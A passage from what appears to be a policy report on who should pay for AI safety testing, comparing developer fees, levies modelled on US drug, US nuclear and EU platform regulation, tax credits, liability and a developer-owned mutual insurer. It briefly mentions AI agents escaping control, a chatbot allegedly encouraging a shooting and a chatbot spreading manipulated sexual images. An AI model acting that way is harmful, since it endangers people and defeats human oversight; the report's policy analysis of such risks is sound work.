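The argument that developers should pay is easiest to make for the weapons filter. The developer already controls the traffic, and Anthropic's latest version adds only about 1% to the cost of running its models. Protecting every possible target of a weapon would cost vastly more. The government can identify the developer and either charge it or require it to run the filter. Taxpayers should still pay for secret knowledge that only a government has, such as the list of nuclear warning signs.

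It is harder to decide who should pay for the hacking test because both sides benefit. In the invented figures used earlier for AISI's Zero Energy range, testing each of three models cost about $189,000. Suppose the developer would otherwise have spent $75,000 on a similar private test. A fee of $75,000 would remove the subsidy and leave taxpayers to pay for the extra information. Charging the full $189,000 would follow the polluter pays principle more closely, and the OECD's 1989 text includes detailed inspections of hazardous sites in the costs that fees can cover.

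The full fee seems fairer, because the developer created the need for the test by building the model. A leading developer could also easily afford it. But a government would first have to make the test compulsory, because a developer could refuse a voluntary test to avoid the fee. Until then, it is better for the government to test models for free than to leave them untested.

It is reasonable for taxpayers, rather than developers, to pay for Indiana University's project on the open models that scientists use. The models have no single maker to bill, and the US National Science Foundation, which is paying for the project, is protecting research that it also funds. If the team found that most of the serious flaws came from one rich company's original models, the foundation would have good reason to ask that company to contribute.

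## Levies, fees and spending requirements

A government that charged AI developers for safety testing would need a rule for dividing the cost among them. It would have to decide who pays, what to base the charge on (revenue, computing, users or the number of reviews), what rate to set, whether to cap the charge, and whether to reserve the money for safety work. A company could owe $30 million under one rule and nothing under another, even if both rules raised the same $100 million in total.

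Governments already charge other industries for regulation. American drug companies and nuclear reactor owners pay for much of their own, and the largest websites in the European Union have done the same since 2023.

### US drug reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. It has collected fees from drug companies under a law that Congress passed in 1992. Each year, it calculates the total to collect before it sets individual fees. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists a base of $1,434.4 million, set by the law. The agency added $72.2 million for inflation, $4 million for recruiting and keeping staff, $4.9 million for extra posts and $40.6 million for other direct costs, for a total of $1,556 million.

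Application fees have to raise 20% of that total, and yearly fees on approved products raise the other 80%. The FDA expected the equivalent of 66.469 full-price applications, its average over ten years, and 2,815 product fees. The two prices follow by division:

$$\frac{0.2 \times \$1{,}556\text{m}}{66.469} \approx \$4.68\text{m} \qquad\qquad \frac{0.8 \times \$1{,}556\text{m}}{2{,}815} \approx \$442{,}000$$

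For the year that began in October 2026, the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application that needs clinical data, half that for one that does not, and $416,857 for each product. Companies pay the application fee when they apply. The agency emailed invoices for the product fee on 18 August, with payment due on 1 October. Both fees fell from the year before, although the base revenue rose by almost 6%, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Fees can fall while revenue rises when the agency expects more payers.

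The 80% share for product fees keeps the FDA's income steady when applications fall. The number of full-price applications dropped from about 82 in 2015 to 45 in 2022. At the 2026 price, receiving 45 applications instead of 66 would cost the FDA about $100 million, or 6% of its target for the year. If application fees raised the whole budget, the same drop would cost it about a third of the target. The FDA also holds a reserve worth 10 to 14 weeks of spending and adjusts its fees if the reserve leaves that range. An AI testing institute would need something similar, because only a handful of companies release leading models, and one delayed launch could cause a shortfall in a budget based on fees per model.

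Small companies can ask the FDA to waive the fee on their first application, and drugs for rare diseases are mostly exempt from it. No company pays more than five product fees a year for one approved application.

The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* states that the charges drug companies pay "are not a fee for service", because the agency pools the money and can spend it on any activity the law allows. This makes the product fee closer to a levy than to a user fee.

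Congress also tried to stop the fees from replacing public money. The FDA may collect them only if it spends at least as much from general taxation on drug reviews as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. In the 2025 financial year that minimum was $288 million. The agency spent $399 million of taxpayers' money and $1,360 million of fees on the reviews, so companies covered 77% of the cost. Their share was 7% in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), and almost all the growth in spending since then has come from fees.

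### US nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects reactors, and must by law recover nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) starts from a budget of $971.5 million and subtracts $152.6 million for activities that the law lets taxpayers cover. After small billing adjustments, $818.8 million remains. The commission expects to collect $188.2 million of this by charging for work on particular applications and inspections, and $630.6 million through annual fees.

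It bills the first kind of work by the hour. The rate is $337, up from $318 the year before, and is calculated by dividing $788.9 million of staff and support costs by 2.34 million working hours. It rose mainly because people left. Their departure reduced salary costs, but general support costs of about $312 million hardly changed and were spread over fewer working hours. An AI testing institute that billed by the hour would face the same problem each time a developer hired away one of its researchers.

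Companies that want to build advanced reactors pay a reduced rate of $154 an hour because Congress removed overheads from it. Taxpayers cover the difference, which is $19.4 million this year. This is a subsidy to new entrants, although the budget lists it as an exclusion.

The annual fee for reactors is a simple equal split. Owners of 95 operating reactors share $527.6 million, so each reactor costs its owner $5.554 million, whatever its size. There were 94 a year earlier, before the Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operation. When $n$ payers split a fixed budget equally and one leaves, each remaining bill rises by

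$$\frac{1}{n-1}$$

When 95 reactors split a fixed total equally, the closure of one raises the fee for each of the others by about 1%. If five AI developers split a total the same way, losing one to a merger, bankruptcy or withdrawal from the country would raise the fee for each of the others by 25%.

The exclusions are a useful precedent for dividing costs between an industry and the public. Taxpayers cover $14.4 million of homeland security work, fee exemptions for non-profit educational institutions and discounts for small firms. The law also excludes university research. But reactor owners pay for some of the commission's own research, including work on cybersecurity and on cracks in steam generators. If AI costs were divided the same way, developers would pay for tests of their models and research on how to run those tests, while taxpayers would pay for university research and intelligence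 about foreign spies.

In August 2026, following an order from President Trump, the commission also introduced fixed caps on what it charges for reviews that end in a safety evaluation. It expects the caps to make costs predictable and its staff more efficient. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which generally supports reforming the fees, disagreed that caps would improve efficiency. A cap doesn't reduce the work a review requires, so when a review is harder than expected, either someone else has to pay for the extra hours or the reviewers have to stop early. Stopping early would be bad when testing a dangerous AI model, because the hardest cases probably deserve the most time.

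### EU supervision of very large platforms

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission directly supervises online services with at least 45 million users in the EU. At the end of 2025, it supervised 22 platforms and two search engines. Their providers pay for the supervision in advance.

Each year the European Commission estimates what it will spend on this work in the following year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) sets out how the Commission divides that sum among the services, according to their average monthly users and how many days of the year they were under supervision. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year, or of its group's net income if the group has combined accounts. The Commission divides any shortfall among providers still below their caps until it has allocated the whole amount.

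The provider then gets a provisional figure and a chance to object. In 2023, TikTok received its figure on 29 September, replied on 12 October and got the final decision on 27 November. Payment is due by the end of the year.

The European Commission charged providers €54.8 million in 2025 for its work in 2026, and every provider paid on time, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The money is reserved for supervision. The Commission had estimated its 2025 costs at €58.2 million but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it recruited staff later than planned. It will subtract the €15.7 million surplus when it estimates its costs for 2027. A regulator that had to return its surplus this way would have little to gain from inflating its estimates.

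The fees are modest. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). The scheme already pays for a little supervision of AI. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X over its use of the chatbot Grok, including the spread of manipulated sexual images.

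Meta and TikTok took the Commission to court over their 2023 bills, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the bills on procedural grounds. To count users consistently, the Commission had relied on data from two outside companies and attached its method to each bill. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the court accepted that a common method was lawful, because what matters is each service's size relative to the others. But it ruled that the Commission should have set out the method in a delegated act, a type of EU rule that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block.

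The companies still owed the money. The annulled bills stay in force while the Commission corrects its method, for at most 12 months after the judgments become final, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on both judgments. The court did not rule on TikTok's objections to how the Commission applied the profit cap. That leaves undecided the most interesting question for AI, which is whether profitable firms can be charged while loss-making ones are exempt. Companies complained about this arrangement, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025).

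Both judgments are under appeal. By March 2026 there were eleven cases, with Google, Amazon and the retailer Zalando among the challengers. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the use of group-wide profits is one of the disputed points. The challenges were still pending in August (Brandstätter, 2026, *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*). A law that charged AI developers could avoid some of these disputes if the law itself defined how to measure a developer's size.

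| | US drug reviews | US nuclear regulation | EU platform supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the charge | Applications and approved products | Hours of work and licences held | Users |
| Current price | $4.6 million per full application, $416,857 per product | $337 an hour, $5.55 million per reactor | €54.8 million in total |
| Limit | Five product fees per approved application | Caps on some review fees | 0.05% of worldwide profit |
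| What taxpayers cover | At least the 1997 amount, adjusted for inflation | $152.6 million of excluded work | €3.6 million of other tasks in 2025 |

### Dividing $100 million among three developers

Suppose an AI testing institute needs $100 million a year, and three developers have revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion. If they pay in proportion to revenue, they owe $60 million, $30 million and $10 million, or 0.1% of revenue each. If the cost is split equally, as it is for reactors, each owes $33.3 million, which is about 0.06% of the largest company's revenue and 0.33% of the smallest's.

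A profit cap changes the result completely. Let $B$ be the budget, $R_i$ a developer's revenue, $\pi_i$ its profit and $\kappa$ the cap as a share of profit. The first calculation of its bill is

$$f_i = \min\!\left(B\,\frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j},\;\; \kappa \max(\pi_i, 0)\right)$$

and the developers still below their caps then share whatever is missing. Say the largest company earns $12 billion, the middle one loses $5 billion and the smallest earns $2 billion.

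| Revenue | Profit | Revenue share | Equal split | Revenue share, capped at 1% of profit | Revenue share, capped at 0.05% of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $12 billion | $60 million | $33.3 million | $85.7 million | $6 million |
| $30 billion | −$5 billion | $30 million | $33.3 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | $10 million | $33.3 million | $14.3 million | $1 million |
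| Total raised | | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $7 million |

With a cap of 1% of profits, the loss-making developer pays nothing and its competitors pay its $30 million share. With the EU's cap of 0.05%, the scheme fails because the two profitable companies together pay at most $7 million, leaving $93 million uncollected. Raising $100 million under that cap requires combined profits of at least $200 billion.

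The EU's rule would have a similar effect on real developers. Anthropic made a large net loss in 2025, so under that rule it would have owed nothing in 2026, however much its models needed testing. It reported an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter of 2026. If it earned that much every quarter and all of it counted as net income, its cap would be just under $2 million a year, compared with AISI's planned yearly budget of about $80 million. OpenAI also lost money in 2025. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion in 2024, so it could owe up to $50 million, but most of that profit came from advertising. A cap based on group profits would therefore make companies that were rich before they sold AI models pay most of the fees, while companies that specialize in AI would pay little or nothing.

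Revenue is a better base. It measures ability to pay, and an accounting charge like the one behind most of Anthropic's 2025 loss does not reduce it. But a levy on revenue could miss a developer that trains a dangerous model before it has any sales, or that gives the model away. A levy on the computing used for training would reach such developers, but it might also fall on a university running an experiment it can barely afford. A government could use revenue as the main base and add a minimum levy for any training run above a very high threshold of computing.

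### Proposals to charge AI developers

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) contains the most detailed recent proposal for charging by use. It calls for research into a tax on the tokens that language models read and write. The tax would add a percentage to the developer's price. Only final consumers would pay it, and the customer's country would collect it, even if the model ran elsewhere.

Tokens are awkward to tax because they are not a standard unit. Two models can split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and only the developer sees the whole process. Irwin and colleagues therefore want the cloud companies that run the models to check the count from outside. If that fails, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and inspect the system's internal workings only after that. A charge on revenue would avoid most of these problems, since tax authorities already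 check companies' sales.

They also compare the token tax with a tax on computing operations. Based on judgment rather than measurement, they rate both as easy to audit but the computing tax as a greater risk to innovation.

The token tax is meant to replace revenue that governments could lose if AI takes over people's jobs, not to fund safety tools. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) has a different aim, to make the public a "co-owner of AI". Both aims require far more money than testing does. A 10% tax on all Anthropic's sales at its 2026 rate would raise about $3.3 billion a year, roughly 40 times AISI's planned budget. If a government adopted such a tax for other reasons, it could reserve a small share by law for safety testing. Otherwise, testers would compete for the money with every other public service.

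A testing fee could also be charged per test, but most of the cost comes from building the test rather than running it. In the earlier estimate for AISI's Zero Energy range, building the test cost about $560,000 and twelve runs of a model cost about $2,000. A fee that covered only the runs would raise almost nothing, and setting one that also covered construction would require guessing how many models would be tested. An annual charge does not make an additional test more expensive, which is a good reason to collect most of the money that way, as the American drug and nuclear regulators do.

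### Dependence on fees, higher prices and relocation

An agency that depends on an industry for its funding may become too friendly to it. Fees cover 77% of the cost of the US Food and Drug Administration's drug reviews and about 84% of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, so losing them would seriously disrupt both agencies' work.

The drug scheme is more concerning because the companies get something in return. Before each five-year renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate performance goals, such as deadlines for reviews. Congress has generally accepted the results unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service also reports that some critics worry reliance on fees could affect the impartiality of FDA scientists, but it presents no evidence that this has happened.

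Deadlines make sense for drug reviews because delaying a good drug hurts patients as well as companies. A developer that pays for AI testing would also want quick results, but the public might be better off if testers took another month. A government could charge developers without letting them negotiate the timetable.

The FDA's authority to collect drug fees expires on 30 September 2027 unless Congress renews it. BIO (2026), an association of biotechnology companies that wants the programme renewed, writes that in earlier rounds layoff notices were prepared for thousands of reviewers because the deadline was approaching. An expiry date gives Congress a regular chance to correct a bad scheme, but it also gives the industry leverage over an agency that cannot afford to lose the money. For a small AI testing institute, permanent authority with a yearly public account of spending seems safer.

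The EU's scheme makes the Commission dependent on the platforms in a different way. They can sue over their bills, though they do not negotiate goals with the Commission. The General Court left the annulled bills in force partly because immediate refunds could have left the Commission with too little money to do its job. An institute with a few months of reserves would be less vulnerable to such a lawsuit.

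The effect on prices is probably small. A one-gigawatt reactor generates roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so an annual fee of $5.554 million adds at most 0.07 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. The EU's €54.8 million comes to at most about 5 cents a year for each user of each service, because every service has at least 45 million users. The earlier estimate was that Anthropic could cover AISI's whole planned budget by raising its prices about 0.25%. Irwin and colleagues say the effect of a token tax on customers' prices still needs economic modelling, but the result would matter little for charges this small.

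A company could not escape any of the three existing schemes by moving abroad. A Swiss drug company pays the FDA's fee to sell in the United States. Chinese-owned TikTok and American-owned Meta both pay the EU's charge because they have users there. A developer could escape a British levy on AI sales only by leaving the British market, and it would hardly give up its revenue there to avoid a charge of a fraction of 1%. A threat to leave would be more credible if the levy were large or if Britain also required changes to the model.

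Open-weight models are the main gap, because there is no sale to tax when someone runs a downloaded copy. Irwin and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem for the token tax, and it would also weaken a levy on revenue.

### A required share of research budgets

A government could also leave the money with developers and tell them how much to spend on safety. The best-known version is a 2023 call for at least a third of AI research funding to go to safety and ethical use, published a week before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Insurance Journal reported that the researchers who wrote it included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

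A levy funds work that the developer does not control, whereas a spending requirement mainly funds the developer's own researchers. The spending requirement may produce better safeguards, but it would not produce an independent check unless the developer chose to hire outsiders.

A third is a very demanding target. A developer with a research budget of $1 billion might spend 6% of it, or $60 million, on safety, in line with Anthropic's estimate for its research computing. To reach a third without increasing the total, it would have to move $273 million from other research. If it kept its other research at $940 million, its safety spending would have to rise to $470 million.

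A company could meet the requirement more cheaply by relabeling its spending than by doing more safety research. It could count ordinary product improvements as safety, or call research on new abilities "product development" so that it no longer counts as research. A law would therefore have to define both safety spending and research spending. A regulator would be the natural body to write the definitions, since the companies have an interest in loose ones. Financial auditors could confirm that the company had paid the salaries and computing bills, but they could not judge whether a project made models safer, so technical reviewers from outside the company would have to examine a sample of projects.

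Some companies objected to the wider push for regulation, citing high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist, replied that there were "more regulations on sandwich shops" than on AI companies. The spending proposal has had little visible effect. The EU's AI Act, which became law the year after the proposal, requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks, but it sets no minimum share of spending. Three years after the call, developers still publish too little for outsiders to know how close their spending is to a third.

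A fixed share also rewards developers for spending money even when they could get the same protection for less. Anthropic made its weapons filter both cheaper to run and harder to get past. That change would have left the company further from its target under a rule that counted spending on filters, but it would have earned full credit under a requirement to pass a specified test.

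## Tax credits, liability and shared insurance

Governments can also influence safety spending by changing what it costs a developer to be careful or careless. A tax credit refunds part of the spending, liability makes the developer pay for harm, and insurance replaces the risk of a huge bill with a yearly premium. The developer still chooses the tools, so no public body has to build them.

### A credit for safety research

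In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) began urging Republicans to include a tax credit for AI safety research in that year's budget bill. According to Axios, lawmakers were likely to prefer this to new rules, because Republicans had almost no interest in regulating the industry. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would let a developer claim 25% of its qualifying spending if it spent more than in the previous year, published its findings with redactions for security, and maintained a public safety policy. The credit would expire after ten years.

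The cost of a 25% tax credit depends on whether it applies to all of a developer's spending or only to the increase over the previous year. If a developer spent $100 million last year and spends $120 million this year, the credit would be $30 million in the first case and $5 million in the second.

| What the 25% applies to | Cost to taxpayers | Cost per extra dollar of research |
|---|---|---|
| All $120 million | $30 million | $1.50 |
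| The $20 million increase | $5 million | $0.25 |

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel illustrates ARI's formula with a hypothetical developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and gets $10 million. The 25% therefore applies to all the qualifying spending, which is the more expensive way to read the formula. But Haykel also calls the $10 million a "tax-exempt portion" of the company's income. A $10 million credit cuts a tax bill by $10 million, whereas exempting $10 million of income from the 21% US corporate tax cuts it by only $2.1 million. ARI describes the plan as a credit throughout, so it probably intends the larger figure, but lawmakers would have to specify whether the benefit is a credit or an exemption.

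Haykel argues that the credit would reward new investment because spending has to rise each year. That is only partly true of a credit on the whole sum. A developer that kept its spending at $100 million would get nothing, while one that spent a dollar more would get $25 million. Each further dollar would earn 25 cents, the same as under the cheaper version. Taxpayers would pay $25 million for an increase that most AI developers would make anyway, because their budgets are growing so fast.

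A developer could also move spending between years. If it alternated between $80 million and $120 million, it would collect $30 million every second year while doing no more research than a company that spent $100 million every year. If the credit applied only to the increase in spending, that payment would fall to $10 million. Measuring the increase against an average of several earlier years would reduce it further.

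The cheaper version gives good value, but 25% is a weak incentive. Baker's imaginary company, which ignores losses beyond $400 billion, would raise its safety spending from $13.3 million to only $15.8 million if the government refunded a quarter of every dollar. Reaching $35.2 million, the best amount for society, would take a 92% credit. In the earlier example of a $10 million test method that saves each developer $4 million, a 25% credit would cut the cost to $7.5 million. That is still more than any one developer would save, so no company would develop the test alone.

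As with a required share of research budgets, there is a serious risk that developers would relabel ordinary work as qualifying research. ARI's list makes this easier because it covers eight broad areas, including data privacy, fairness and "human-AI collaboration". A developer could classify $40 million of work on making its chatbot easier to use as human-AI collaboration and gain another $10 million in credit. Having to publish the findings would discourage this, since outsiders could see what the money had paid for.

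A credit that only reduces tax is also worth nothing, at least at first, to a company that owes no tax. Anthropic's large loss in 2025 would have put it in that position. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, so that the government pays the company in cash, or transferable, so that the company can sell it to a profitable company. A refundable credit is much like a grant, except that the government does not choose the project.

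Two law professors at the University of Alabama, Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, propose combining tax credits with penalties. The credits in their 2025 proposal, which TaxProf Blog summarises, include some for basic and applied safety research and some for consumers who buy safe AI products. Developers that did not comply would face escalating tax penalties, and the government would spend the revenue on public safety research. The penalties would affect companies that are not interested in a voluntary credit, but they would be an unreliable source of research funding. If ten developers each owed $20 million, the research programme would get $200 million, but if nine then complied, it would get only $20 million. The consumer credit would require somebody to certify which products are safe.

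### Liability as a reason to buy safety tools

Liability gives a developer a reason to buy a safety tool if the tool saves more in expected damages than it costs. The expected saving is roughly

$$V = \Delta p \times q \times \frac{\min(D, A)}{(1+r)^T}$$

Here $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the chance of an accident, $q$ is the chance that the victims win in court, $D$ is the damage and $A$ is the most the company can lose. The bottom of the fraction accounts for delay, where $T$ is the number of years before the company pays and $r$ is the yearly return it can earn on the money in the meantime.

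Suppose a tool costs $2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $5 million of expected harm a year, so it is well worth buying. The table shows what the tool is worth to the developer, assuming a 10% return.

| Situation | Expected saving | Does the developer buy the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| It would pay all the damages at once | $5 million | Yes |
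| It would pay after eight years | $2.3 million | Yes, but only just |
| It has only $300 million to lose | $1.5 million | No |
| Victims win one case in four | $1.25 million | No |
| All three problems apply | $175,000 | No |

Courts could award four times the damages in the cases that victims win, to make up for the cases they lose. That would not help against a company that has run out of money.

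An American lawsuit shows how uncertain a victim's chances in court are. After a gunman attacked Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. In September 2026, 17 months after the shooting, the two sides were still arguing over whether the case could go ahead.

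AI developers have fewer legal defences than social media companies did. Section 230, a US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, has not protected chatbots in court, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). The number of cases is also growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026.

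Congress may change the law. Treasury Secretary Bessent wants AI companies to remain liable, and a bipartisan group of senators wants to go further. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that the senators proposed civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models. They argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by AI agents that escape control.

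The European Union is closer to having clear rules. It has had common rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money that the agent loses. The directive also lets a court presume a defect or its effect if the victim shows that it is likely but the case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult.

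This should give developers more reason to prevent injuries, but little new reason to prevent hacking that costs companies money. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links renewed calls for such a law to recent incidents with AI agents, and notes that the debate now covers harm during testing. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers were divided in October. A Green member in favour of new rules argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in a house.

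Liability can also lead companies to spend on lawyers instead of safety. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes how, after some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by the insurer stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings could be evidence of negligence. The company then learned less about preventing the next attack. Liability without fault removes much of the reason to hide such evidence. Trout points to American workplaces, where injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945 after new laws had made employers clearly responsible.

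### An insurer that developers would own

Insurance could make liability work better, because a developer would pay for its risks through yearly premiums instead of only after a lawsuit. It could also make developers less careful, since an insured company has less to lose from an accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by charging risky customers more, inspecting them, or refusing to cover them.

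Few commercial insurers want to cover AI disasters. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes insurers withdrawing from AI risks. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a developer to pay 6% to 10% of the insured amount each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and expects cover to become unavailable well below $2 billion. Insurers usually aim to pay out about half of their premiums in claims, so a 10% premium would make sense if they expected a total loss once every 20 years. They may also charge that much because they have no good estimate of the risk.

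In September 2026, Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that the leading AI developers form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Members would jointly pay for accidents, so each would have a financial interest in how careful the others were. The mutual would set safety standards, organise peer reviews of members' incidents, and fund shared safety research. Most court cases end in a settlement between lawyers without anyone investigating what went wrong, and the reviews would fill that gap.

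Shared research is the part most relevant to safety tools. A mutual could pay for the $10 million test method out of its members' premiums, so nobody would have to persuade each developer to contribute. Fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia worked in a similar way. A brick house protects the neighbours' houses too, so an insurer that covered the whole street had more reason to encourage brick than any one homeowner did.

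Trout, Kvist and Dattani have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Kvist and Dattani founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and Trout has worked for it. The biographies in their *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* partly disclose these ties. Their stake in the industry is a reason to check their main historical example, nuclear power.

Developers might not join a mutual voluntarily, because the largest can insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent company. A captive cannot put pressure on its owner, so Trout proposes a law requiring the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of catastrophe cover that captives could not provide. If a mutual did not form, the government could make insurance companies offer the cover jointly, at a higher price. Even if the annual premium were 10% of the cover, it would be $200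 million, about 0.6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026.

### How nuclear insurance works

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a nuclear industry mutual, covers its members' own losses, such as damage to a plant and the cost of cleaning up the site, but does not insure the public. US rules require at least $1.06 billion of this insurance at each site, and only NEIL provides it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

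After a large loss, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium. Under its *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for a plant in Texas, the operator paid $4.785 million and could have owed another $47.85 million. The insurance rating company AM Best (2024) notes that NEIL had never used this power. To make sure members can pay, NEIL requires them to have a sound credit rating or provide collateral. It also employs nuclear engineers who work with members to prevent losses.

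A separate law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, covers harm to the public from nuclear accidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes its layers of compensation.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | A pool of private insurance companies | $500 million per site |
| Second | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, in equal shares after the accident | About $15 billion |
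| Surcharge | The same owners | About $0.8 billion |
| Anything more | Congress decides | Not specified |

The industry's liability is capped at about $16.3 billion in total. In return, after a severe accident the owners give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove fault. But collecting the whole second layer would take more than six years, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor.

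The second layer has never had to pay. The most expensive American accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If a similar accident involved three American reactors, the liability limit would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to find at least another $42 billion or leave victims without full compensation. Critics call this cap a subsidy because owners do not pay for the protection. Supporters reply that it gives victims an assured source of money at little cost to taxpayers.

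Copying the second layer would be difficult with so few AI developers. If five companies each accepted the same charge as a reactor owner, about $158 million, they would raise only $790 million. Raising $15 billion would require $3 billion from each. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, instead proposes a system in which developers must buy private insurance, an industry pool covers frequent smaller losses, and the federal government insures the extreme ones. The pool would bear less of the losses than it does in the nuclear system, and taxpayers would bear more.

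### Setting premiums without past losses

Nuclear insurers provide the best evidence that premiums can be roughly right without much loss data. A 1981 study inferred from their prices that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government report at the time estimated one in every 20,000 years of operation. With 100 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean an accident every four years, and the government's would mean one every 200 years. Trout cites a 1992 analysis of actual events that found the insurers' figure more accurate.

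Insurers did much worse when they had not thought of a danger. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for epidemics, but insurers that covered business interruptions had not expected long lockdowns and lost heavily.

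Each year, the US Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack, which may include cyberattacks on data centres, and asks insurers to estimate their losses from it, according to AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*. The same method could work for a scenario in which an AI agent escapes control, so that insurers consider the danger in advance.

Insurers can also test an AI model for much less than it costs to test a nuclear reactor. AISI's twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra against a whole simulated network cost only about $2,000. But such a test measures only what a model can do, while a premium also depends on how often people will misuse the model and how much damage that will cause. A model's abilities can also change within months, much faster than a reactor changes.

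A mutual can tolerate inaccurate prices better than an ordinary insurer, because it can return money to its members after quiet years and demand more after an accident. If it could demand up to ten times the annual premium, as NEIL can, five developers each paying $100 million a year could owe up to $5 billion more in total. Errors in relative prices matter more. If a careful developer and a reckless one of the same size pay the same premium, the careful one subsidises its rival, and neither lowers its premium by buying a better safety tool. Trout argues that even crude premiums based on size would still discourage developers from deploying models too widely. To get developers to buy particular tools, the mutual would probably have to make those tools a condition of cover, as cyber insurers do with a second login check.

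### Whether rivals would police one another

The small number of AI developers makes it harder to raise money but gives each one more reason to watch the others. Reactor owners pay about 1% of the second layer per reactor. If five AI developers shared losses equally, a $1 billion accident at one would cost each of the other four $200 million.

The University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog post suggests a related scheme in which AI companies would share the damages that one of them could not pay, giving them a reason to monitor each other. It points out that many of the largest American law firms insure one another through mutuals even though they compete for clients. AI developers may find it harder to monitor each other. Anthropic removed evidence from a METR assessment because it might have helped other developers move faster, and it would presumably be even less willing to show such evidence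 to engineers from OpenAI. To avoid this problem, a mutual could hire its own inspectors and show members only the inspectors' conclusions.

Peer review in the nuclear industry has been better at finding problems than at fixing them. After the Three Mile Island accident, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. In December 1984, the institute found "clear evidence of declining performance" at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and called the problems longstanding, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The plant kept running until 31 March 1987, when the government regulator ordered it to shut down. In January 1988, the institute's president was still writing to the operator about "serious performance problems", according to a letter from the operator (Austin, 1988).

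The industry's reviewers therefore saw the trouble more than two years before the shutdown, but a regulator had to stop the plant. If the law required developers to have a mutual's cover, the mutual could threaten to withdraw that cover, which would put more pressure on them than criticism. But competitors could misuse that power to shut out a rival. Trout notes that US law exempts insurers from many competition rules but still forbids boycotts, so a mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. A government would probably need to hear appeals and keep its own power to stop a dangerous model.

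### Who finally pays

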